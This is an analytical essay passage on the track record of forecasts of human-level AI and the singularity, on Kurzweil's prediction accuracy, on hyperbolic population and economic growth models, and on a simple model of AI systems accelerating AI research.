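Vinge has been right about the early end of his range, since the singularity did not arrive before 2005. The physicist Heinz von Foerster derived his much older date, 13 November 2026, from a curve of population growth, and it had nothing to do with AI.

Writers usually date Simon's prediction about work to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, added that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that he meant human-level AI. But people could keep those jobs even if machines were better at everything, because employers would use the machines where their lead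 was greatest. The forecast failed on either reading, since no machine in 1980 could do all the work that people did.

Good revised his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he named 1978, which was sixteen years away. In 1970 he named 1994, which was twenty-four years away, plus or minus ten years. Even the latest date in that range, 2004, has passed.

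The most extreme prediction of the period is probably a fake. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied it at the time and later said the journalist, Brad Darrach, had made it up. Errors in Darrach's article make Minsky's account more believable. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he wrote that a robot named Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach complained that he described demonstrations he never saw.

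The Life quotation shouldn't count against Minsky, but his own writing was optimistic too. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which means by 1997 if a generation is thirty years.

Turing's forecast is the most modest in the table, because he expected only that a machine would fool people some of the time in a five-minute conversation. When Kurzweil and Kapor made their bet in 2002, they still disagreed about whether any machine would pass a longer version of the test by 2029.

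### What most researchers expected

In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists answered a poll on when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, no respondents chose five years, one chose ten, sixteen chose twenty, twenty chose fifty, and twenty-six chose more than fifty.

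Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, wrote that these scientists didn't seem especially optimistic, because almost three quarters of their answers had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year answers reached their date in 2022, when no computer could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. So 37 of the 63 answers, including the median, were too early.

As a group, the researchers were too optimistic, but much less so than Simon. Their median answer was fifty years, compared with his twenty. The 26 who expected a longer wait can still be right, and some of them would be right even if human-level AI arrived next year.

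AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote little about how the poll was done and may not have run it himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. They answered sixteen years after the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI research, when they had already seen plenty of disappointments. In 1960 the same people might have made predictions closer to Simon's.

### Why famous quotations overstate the optimism

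Of the AI researchers who gave predictions in 1972, seventeen said twenty years or less and 46 expected a longer wait. All seventeen had turned out to be wrong by 1992. A historian that year who had only those seventeen answers would have concluded that the AI researchers of 1972 were far too optimistic, because she would not have known about the other 46.

Dated predictions from the 1950s and 1960s probably have a similar bias. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not include a date for human-level AI. The few people who named one may have been unusually optimistic, like those in Maes's sample.

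A few of the doubters left a record. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, described the problem of machines outsmarting people in 1963 as "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. On a 1961 panel, Minsky bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, answered, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" McCarthy had told Pierce on the same panel that his general picture of computing was almost completely false, but Pierce said he was not at all converted.

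In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. People and computers would have to work together until machines could, and he allowed that this period might last ten years or 500.

The 1980s AI boom also has a worse reputation than it deserves. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Many people exaggerated what these programs could do, but few promised human-level AI. AI Impacts' cleaned-up collection of predictions includes only three from between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolations of computing power. Senior researchers invented the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, during the boom, to warn their colleagues about what follows inflated promises.

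By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 predictions in the same collection come from a few social circles: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. This is a further reason to be careful with the patterns researchers have found in the collection, including the lack of a connection between forecasters' ages and the dates they predicted.

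Famous sceptics made bad predictions too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a scathing report comparing AI research to alchemy. Both Muehlhauser and Armstrong's team think he understood the weaknesses of the field's methods remarkably well for an outsider. He correctly expected the optimism of the time to fade, but he also suggested that computers might be close to their limits and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent ones. Armstrong's team point out that by 2014 digital computers had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and could beat anyone at chess.

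### How accurate Kurzweil has been

Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI and the singularity are still in the future, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains well over a hundred of his predictions for 2009 and 2019. Several people have graded those predictions, with very different results.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* quotes a score that Kurzweil gave himself in early 2010. That October he published a longer review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He counted 115 of his predictions for 2009 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that the predictions would come true within a few years.

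Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to mark each prediction for 2009 as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to classify. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers for the 2019 predictions. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results of that round.

| Who graded | Predictions for | Number of predictions | Share counted as right |
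|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% correct or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% of marks true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% of marks true or weakly true |

A software engineer graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions and found that 7% were right as written.

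The first three rows cover the same book and year, yet even the number of predictions differs because the graders divided the text differently. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers in 2009 would come in a wide range of sizes and shapes and would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. The first part was plainly true and the second was doubtful at best. A grader who splits the sentence can mark one prediction right and one wrong, while one who doesn't can mark the whole sentence wrong.

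The graders also read ordinary words differently. *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* points out that "X is Y" might mean that X is always Y, is commonly Y, or has been Y at least once.

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which have circuits stacked in layers instead of laid out flat, would be "commonly used" in 2009. He and IEEE Spectrum agreed about how widely the chips were used, but gave the prediction opposite marks because they interpreted "commonly" differently. Kurzweil marked it correct because most chips made for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices were stacked. IEEE Spectrum marked it wrong because stacked chips were still a niche product. Its article cites a market survey that expected them to reach only about 6% of the non-memory market by 2015, and Kurzweil cites a similar forecast in his own defence.

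Armstrong's figures are more independent than Kurzweil's, but they also have problems. In the 2009 round, one volunteer graded all 172 statements and so supplied nearly a third of the 531 marks. The percentages also count marks, not predictions. If we average the marks for each of the 105 statements about 2019, only three are closest to "true", which lowers that share from 12% to 3%. Critics of Kurzweil have emphasized this result, but the same averaging also lowers the "false" share from 52% to 30%, because any disagreement between graders pulls a statement's average towards the middle of the scale.

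The share of predictions that came true means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. By 1987, IEEE Spectrum notes, the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil's admirers often credit him with foreseeing in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks. Armstrong and colleagues, however, thought many of his predictions for 2009 were specific enough to make 42% impressive. They were less impressed by how he marked his own predictions. They concluded that he extrapolates computing trends well but makes poor use of feedback, so readers should trust his model more than his judgement.

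Whether Kurzweil's predictions run early or late matters more for his 2045 date than how many of them came true. Many of his misses were things he expected too soon. For 2019 he predicted phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that you might not know whether the other person was in the room. Some of his readers think his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019, though nobody seems to have graded them again. If they are right, and his forecasts tend to run ten years early, the singularity should arrive in 2055. If things take twice as long as he expects, the forty years from 2005 to 2045 become eighty, and it should arrive in 2085, too late even for a forty-year window counted from 2026.

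His forecast for longevity escape velocity has a worse record. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. In 2024, he expected this in the early 2030s. His predicted date had moved about twenty years later in 23 years, while his date for the singularity remained 2045. In the 2001 essay, he also put the current gain at almost half a year per year, although American life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years per year. These errors may come from wishful thinking or from his general optimism.

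### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media posts about AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

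| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
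| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted scores on research problems and mathematics well, but their predictions for hacking were twenty points too low. Some had assumed companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for a dangerous skill.

The error about revenue is the most surprising, because people who expect human-level AI by 2030 should be the least likely to underestimate the industry. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so starting from the correct figure would have raised their forecasts to at most $19.2 billion, still far below actual revenue.

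The forecasters also underestimated a danger. Their median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did so. One such miss is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI models could help non-experts.

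People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later, but the difference could have been chance. So we can't tell from one year of results whose date is right. Two people can predict the same test scores for next year and still expect human-level AI decades apart, because they disagree about whether the tests measure most of what matters or leave out the hard part.

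Individual forecasts that attracted attention were mostly too optimistic. Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated AI. Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which jessicata judged false in any sense that mattered, although some readers found his meaning unclear. Others expected AI to win a million-dollar mathematics prize or to replace half of all office workers. One person predicted a score of 75% on the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model jessicata found scored 37.2%.

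The critic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single AI system would manage more than four of a list of demanding tasks by the end of 2025. In 2023, Jessicata doubted that AI would solve problems like a word puzzle of hers by 2025, but it did.

She also warns that people who expect a lot to happen are more likely to make striking predictions about the next year. Her sample therefore exaggerates optimism, as the famous quotations from the 1960s do. Epoch AI's survey is less open to this distortion because everyone answered the same questions, though most of those who chose to answer were enthusiasts.

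Some forecasts run to the end of 2026. In 2025 Musk thought that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would certainly arrive the next. David Patterson saw "zero chance" of reaching the end of 2026 without AGI. Both forecasts were made with certainty, so a single miss would refute either one.

Other forecasters have already moved their dates. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an intelligence explosion published in April 2025, gave a rough median of 2028 for an AI system that could do all the coding of a top company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. Later that year Eli Lifland, a co-author, put his own median assumptions into a model and got May 2031 for a similar milestone. His co-authors' figures may differ, but a shift of about three years in less than one indicates how uncertain such dates are.

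### What a missed date tells us about later ones

A predicted event can still happen after its date has passed, though people often conclude that it never will, or at least not for a long time. Simon's forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1967 failed, but IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997. Kurzweil, writing in the 1980s, had predicted that it would happen by 1998.

Suppose that in 2005 a forecaster gave the singularity a 20% chance of arriving by 2025, a 40% chance of arriving between 2026 and 2045, and a 40% chance of arriving later or not at all. It didn't arrive by 2025, so she has to drop the first 20% and scale up the remaining 80% to total 100%. The chance she gives to the period from 2026 to 2045 rises from 40% to 40 ÷ 80, or 50%. That is now also her chance of a singularity by 2045, which was 60% in her original forecast.

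This works only if the miss gives her no reason to doubt the thinking behind her forecast, but it often does. For example, she might start out thinking two theories equally likely. If progress is easy, a singularity has an 80% chance of arriving in any twenty-year period in which it hasn't already happened. If progress is hard, the chance is 5%. She should then give the first twenty years a 42.5% chance, the average of the two. If those years pass without a singularity, she should lower the probability that progress is easy from 50% to about 17%, which leaves only about an 18% chance for the next twenty years.

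How much a failed forecast should count against a new one therefore depends on whether both rest on the same reasoning. Many early researchers believed that the skill behind good chess was the core of human intelligence, so a program that mastered chess would lead to human-level AI. That belief was wrong, but few people who forecast human-level AI today rely on it.

The failed predictions are a reason to be less confident in experts. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were among the best-qualified people in the world, and they thought ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time.

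Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 will be a fairer test of his 2045 date than Simon's or Good's failed predictions, because he derives both dates from the same trends. If no machine passes his bet's strict version of the Turing test by 2029, his date for the singularity should move later too, since he allows sixteen years between the two, and there would also be reason to doubt the trends. A pass would be weaker evidence about the 2045 date, because a machine could fool the judges without leading to the medical robots or the links between brains and computers that he expects by then.

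## Extrapolating long-run growth to a date

Kurzweil derives his dates by extending trends in computing. Others have extended trends in population or economic output and arrived at dates between 2026 and the 2050s. The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because some curves rise forever without reaching infinity and others reach it in a particular year.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

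In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argues that each stage of evolution or technology produces better methods, which the next stage builds on. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. As computers improve, people also spend more on them, which speeds up progress further.

Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how many instructions per second each could carry out for $1,000. The scale is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would make a straight line, but his line curves upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate is itself growing exponentially.

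The machines on the graph used five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach their limits by 2019 and another technology to replace them. In a later interview with the NZ Herald, he pointed to the graph's line, which covered 85 years of computing power per dollar, and said it showed why the singularity was only 20 years away.

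Extrapolating a growth trend gives a date only once someone chooses a threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil chose his. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 10²⁶ for ten billion brains, and expects $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, which is a billion times $1,000, each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which is his threshold.

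An appendix to his book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives the equation he fitted to the twentieth-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11

By this equation, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of all human brains in 2049. With spending of a trillion dollars a year, computing also reaches his threshold for the singularity in 2049, four years after the date he gives.

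A larger uncertainty is whether the doubling time keeps shrinking, as the equation assumes. Starting from the equation's value for 2005, computing per dollar would reach the threshold in about 2056 if it doubled every year, or in about 2107 if it doubled every two years.

The equation's date for one brain has passed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading consumer graphics card in 2023, cost about $1,600 and did roughly 80 trillion single-precision calculations per second, or 50 trillion per $1,000. The equation's figure was 10,000 trillion per $1,000, which is 200 times as many. AI programs can often use less precise arithmetic, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

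Kurzweil's forecast also depends on software, which he expects to come from studying the brain. He argues that brain scanners and databases are improving exponentially, as hardware is. AI Impacts points out that he never compares this progress with progress in hardware or measures it in years. Knowledge of the brain could double every year and still take until 2045 or 2145 to be good enough, depending on how much scientists have left to learn.

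### Whether an exponential curve can point to a date

Kelly, who formulated the Maes-Garreau law, also objected to the mathematics. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argued that an exponential curve seems about to turn vertical wherever you stop drawing it.

Kelly called the singularity "a traveling mirage" because the point where an exponential curve seems to take off depends on where the plot ends. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and you plot it for thirty years on ordinary graph paper. The line stays near the bottom of the page for more than twenty years and then rises steeply. To fit ten more years on the page, you have to shrink the vertical scale about a thousandfold. The earlier rise then looks flat, and the steep part appears near year forty instead.

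Kelly made a similar complaint about "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's book. It plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with one axis showing how long ago each happened and the other how long the next took to follow. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present and found that the singularity should be happening as he wrote. Kelly thought people in almost any earlier period could have drawn the same chart and reached the same conclusion about their own time.

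Part of this pattern comes from the choice of axes. The gap between two past events can't be longer than the time since the earlier one, so a milestone from ten years ago has a gap of at most ten years, while one from a billion years ago can have a gap of hundreds of millions. People also remember recent events in more detail. Kurzweil points out that fifteen lists of milestones show the same acceleration, but their compilers all looked back from roughly the same period, so they could share the same bias.

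Kelly's argument defeats any attempt to find the singularity in the shape of an exponential curve, because such a curve has no special point. That rules out Kurzweil's claim that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which growth becomes noticeable. But Kurzweil gets 2045 from a level of computing power, and an exponential curve passes any given level on a definite date, just as a debt growing at 5% a year will pass a million dollars on a definite date.

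Kurzweil also answers the objection that nothing ever becomes infinite. *A singularity q + a* (2005) places the singularity at the time when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. It compares this to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. Such a horizon depends on the observer's limits and does not require anything to reach infinity.

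This is a reasonable reply, but the date still depends on how much change people can follow, which Kurzweil does not measure. His billionfold threshold is for hardware, and people might lose track of events well before or well after hardware reaches it.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to extending the trend at all and doubted that progress had even accelerated. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and an 80% fall in child mortality in industrialised countries. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. His choice of inventions is subjective, as any list of milestones is, but the comparison shows that people's lives need not change as fast as computers improve.

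Nordmann also thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it. Forecasters who apply the same growth rate to medicine or brain research assume it will hold without such a plan. In 2002 people could send two bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send forty. Enthusiasts concluded that the link would match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, a limit that doesn't show up in the trend.

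Nordmann was less fair when he accused believers of extending Moore's law indefinitely, since Kurzweil expected it to end. But Kurzweil's forecast depends on a new technology arriving each time an old one reaches its limits, and the four successful replacements so far don't guarantee that another will follow.

### Growth that reaches infinity

Exponential growth gives no date of its own because its rate stays constant. If the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, the curve can reach infinity in a finite time. Let x be the size of the economy and suppose that

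dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

The left side is the speed at which the economy grows, k is a constant, and e measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the economy's size. The growth rate, g, equals k·x^e. If e is 1, doubling the economy's size doubles its growth rate. If e is 0.5, doubling the size raises the growth rate by about 41%, and if e is 0, growth is exponential.

To find the date, follow the quantity x^(−e), which gets smaller as the economy gets larger. The equation makes it fall by the same amount, e·k, every year. It must therefore reach zero, and at that moment x is infinite. Dividing today's value by the yearly fall gives the number of years left:

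T = 1/(e·g)

If e is 1 and the economy now grows by 2.5% a year, T is 1/0.025, or forty years. The first doubling takes 20 years, compared with 28 at a constant 2.5%, because growth rises to 5% by the end of it. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A curve starting in 2026 therefore reaches infinity in 2066, at the end of the later forty-year window.

A smaller e moves the date a long way.

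| e | Years to infinity if growth is now 2.5% | Date counted from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2066 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 2106 |
| 0.25 | 160 | 2186 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 2426 |
| 0 | Never | None |

The date is less sensitive to today's growth rate. With e at 1, growth of 3% gives 2059 and growth of 2% gives 2076.

The wrong choice of e can also produce a date that keeps moving. Suppose the economy grows at a steady 2.5% a year, but a forecaster assumes that e is 1. In 2026 she calculates that the singularity will come in 2066. In 2036 growth is still 2.5%, so she calculates 2076. If she keeps assuming that e is 1 and recalculates from the current growth rate, her date will always be forty years away.

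Kurzweil considered and rejected equations that reach infinity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he writes that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and that the data match a double exponential. A double exponential grows faster than any ordinary exponential in the long run but is finite at every date.

His choice depends partly on how much people gain from being connected. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that the value of a network of n people is proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this too high, since the internet would not become twice as useful to him if it doubled in size, and he preferred n × log n. Knowledge reaches infinity on a definite date if its growth rate is proportional to its square, but never does if the rate is proportional to knowledge times its logarithm.

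In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec also examined how strong the assumptions must be to produce a singularity rather than exponential growth. He first assumed that every new idea multiplies the power of computers, and that computers produce new ideas in proportion to their power. This led to a singularity, but he thought the first assumption was too optimistic because new ideas often make old ones obsolete. He weakened it step by step and still got a singularity until he made computing power directly proportional to knowledge, which gave exponential growth.

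Growth even slightly faster than exponential gives a date at which the curve reaches infinity, because any e above zero is enough. No historical record is accurate enough to distinguish an e of exactly 0 from an e of 0.01, so data alone can't settle whether a curve ever reaches infinity. They can at best show whether e was large enough to give a date soon.

### Von Foerster's date for infinite population

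In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois applied an equation of this kind to the world's population. Crowding slows the growth of most species, but the three argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive and therefore grow faster.

They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. If t is the date in years, the population is

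N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an e of about 1. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026, and the predicted population becomes infinite. The researchers gave a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, but they also named an exact day, Friday 13 November 2026. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) explains that the day was a joke, because it would be von Foerster's 115th birthday.

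They were describing what would happen if the population kept growing as it had for two millennia, and none of them expected it to become infinite. They suggested that families should have only slightly more than two children each. The next table compares their formula with approximate United Nations estimates for the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
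| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked cautious. Umpleby, who followed it for decades, titled a 1987 paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms found that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date (Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*). By early 2026 the formula's prediction was about 25 times too high.

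The growth rate showed the forecast failing earlier than the total population did. The formula requires growth of 1.6% a year in 1965 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then declined, falling below the required rate in the mid-1970s. The population was by then far enough above the formula's curve to stay above it for about another twenty years. Someone watching only the total during those years would have thought the forecast was succeeding, although its reasoning had already failed.

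The reasoning failed because people started having fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes the earlier population surge to medicine, hygiene and better food supplies keeping more children alive, rather than to parents having more babies. Once most children survived, families chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026).

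Later fits of the same kind of curve gave later dates. *Hominid evolution* (2010) found that a date near 2040 matched the population data from before 2000. A physics blog, *End of the world in 2026?*, reports that a date of about 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent rises from 0.99 to 1.17. The original margin of 5.5 years was therefore much too narrow, because it allowed for errors in the population estimates but not for the curve having the wrong shape.

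Recent papers treat the curve as a description of the past. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds that it fits the first 290 years of the industrial era very well, but that population has followed a different pattern for the last six decades. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* moves the date to 2030 and replaces the singularity with a peak in population, followed by decline. The United Nations expects the peak more than fifty years later, in 2084, at 10.3 billion people.

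*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to be cautious about the date von Foerster's curve predicts. It derives the curve from a more general growth equation by assuming that the population's effect on its own growth rate is small. That effect becomes enormous near the singularity, so the approximation fails around the predicted date.

### Dates from economic history

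In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the long acceleration. More people have more ideas, and an idea can help everyone who hears of it. In a poor society, better technology feeds more people, who then have more ideas. Using population estimates from one million BC to 1990, Kremer found that the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size for most of that time.

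He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, which included Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, and the smallest ones had the least. This comparison supports his mechanism without relying on the shape of a curve. However, his model does not require growth to become infinite, because people in it have fewer children once they are rich enough.

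Economic output accelerated even faster than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a curve proportional to 1/(t₀ − t)², where t₀ is the date of infinity, fits world output from AD 1 to 1973 almost perfectly. The curve's annual growth rate is 2/(t₀ − t), so the nearly 5% annual growth in world output between 1950 and 1973 implies infinite output in the early 2000s. Growth slowed instead. The curve fit almost two thousand years of estimates, but the date it implied proved wrong within about thirty years of the last data point.

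The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) fitted similar curves to population, economic output and stock-market indices, and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years. They expected an abrupt change to a new pattern of growth rather than literally infinite growth. They noted that population growth had peaked around 1970 and read this as a sign that the change had begun.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) adds random shocks to the equation, so that growth could have been faster or slower by chance. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures rather than a single curve. Roodman fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and found a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite. That is two years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity, but the agreement means little because Kurzweil's date is based on computer prices and a chosen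 threshold rather than the size of the economy.

Roodman did not believe in the infinity either, and took it as a sign that an economy with this kind of feedback is unstable. When he added the depletion of natural resources, the model could also produce a collapse. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the long historical pattern suggests, which is a reason to expect a later date than his median, or none.

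In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, another economist, fitted the same history with separate periods of steady growth for hunting, farming and industry, rather than a curve that reaches infinity. The economy doubled roughly every 200,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and, in recent times, every fifteen under industry. It grew a few hundredfold in each completed period.

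If that pattern continues, a new period could begin within the next century, with an economy that doubles in weeks or days. Most people would call that a singularity, although output would remain finite. Hanson considered the evidence weak. There have been only two such transitions, so nobody can say how regular they are.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions the data behind all of these models. Historians have so little evidence for world population before about 1500 that many ancient figures are close to guesses. Without those figures, the main thing left to explain is the industrial revolution. A single jump from slow to fast growth would explain it about as well as a smooth curve heading for infinity, but would not predict when another jump would come.

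In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were about to cause an economic singularity, productivity growth should be speeding up, and capital, which includes computers and software, should be taking a growing share of income. Most of his tests came out negative, and the positive signs were changing so slowly that they pointed to a singularity at about the end of this century or later. His data predate the recent AI boom, so they cannot show whether it has changed the trend. But his method suits the question better than fitting another curve to ancient population figures, because it looks for signs that the proposed cause is operating.

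### What a curve can say without a mechanism

The acceleration in these curves came from a loop in which more people had more ideas and better technology supported more people. The extrapolated date depends on that loop still working, but it stopped in the second half of the twentieth century, when people had fewer children as they grew richer. The title of an essay on the SSC Podcast (2019), "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", refers to this change.

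The e that best fits the past may therefore not be the e of the future. Even if economists knew exactly how strongly growth responded to size between 10,000 BC and 1960, they could not use that figure for 2045 without knowing what now plays the role that population once did. AI systems that do AI research might restore the loop, since people can build computers much faster than they can raise children, but the historical data contain no example of this.

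Even without a mechanism, a curve can support a conditional forecast that people can check early. If e is 1 and growth is 2.5% in 2026, growth should reach 3.3% in 2036 and 5% in 2046. Steady growth of 2.5% through 2036 would refute this path to a singularity in 2066.

It would not rule out a singularity by some other route. In the version Moravec thought most realistic, people add to knowledge at a steady pace while computers add to it in proportion to their power. Progress looks linear at first because the computers contribute so little, then looks exponential, and finally goes to infinity. For most of that time, a forecaster could not estimate a date from total progress and would have to measure the computers' contribution separately.

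## AI systems that do AI research: models of the feedback and measurements of it

The feedback loop that sped up population growth stopped when families got smaller, but AI companies may have started one that doesn't depend on family size. Their researchers use AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This helps them build better AI systems, which do a larger share of the next round of research.

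Good's intelligence explosion is the same loop without people. The loop doesn't necessarily lead to an explosion, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress speeds up only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Many writers call the loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to a note from METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research that AI does entirely alone. The blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". He was describing researchers and models working together on the next models, which fits the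 weakest of these definitions.

### A simple model of the loop

Let S stand for the efficiency of AI software. If a company can get the same performance from half the computing power, S has doubled.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the company never buys another computer. When S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^a, where a is the return to research effort. It is probably below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. But each doubling of S also uses up easy ideas, which divides the speed of progress by 2^b. The growth rate of S is therefore

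g = k·S^(a−b)

where k is a constant. This is the growth equation from the previous section with a − b as its exponent, so any value above zero reaches infinity on a definite date.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If a − b is 0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The second takes about ten and a half months, the third about nine, and all the doublings together, however many there are, take no more than about 7.7 years. If a − b is −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes three and a half years. Software then keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

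Real software has limits, but the model can still tell us whether progress would speed up until it met one.

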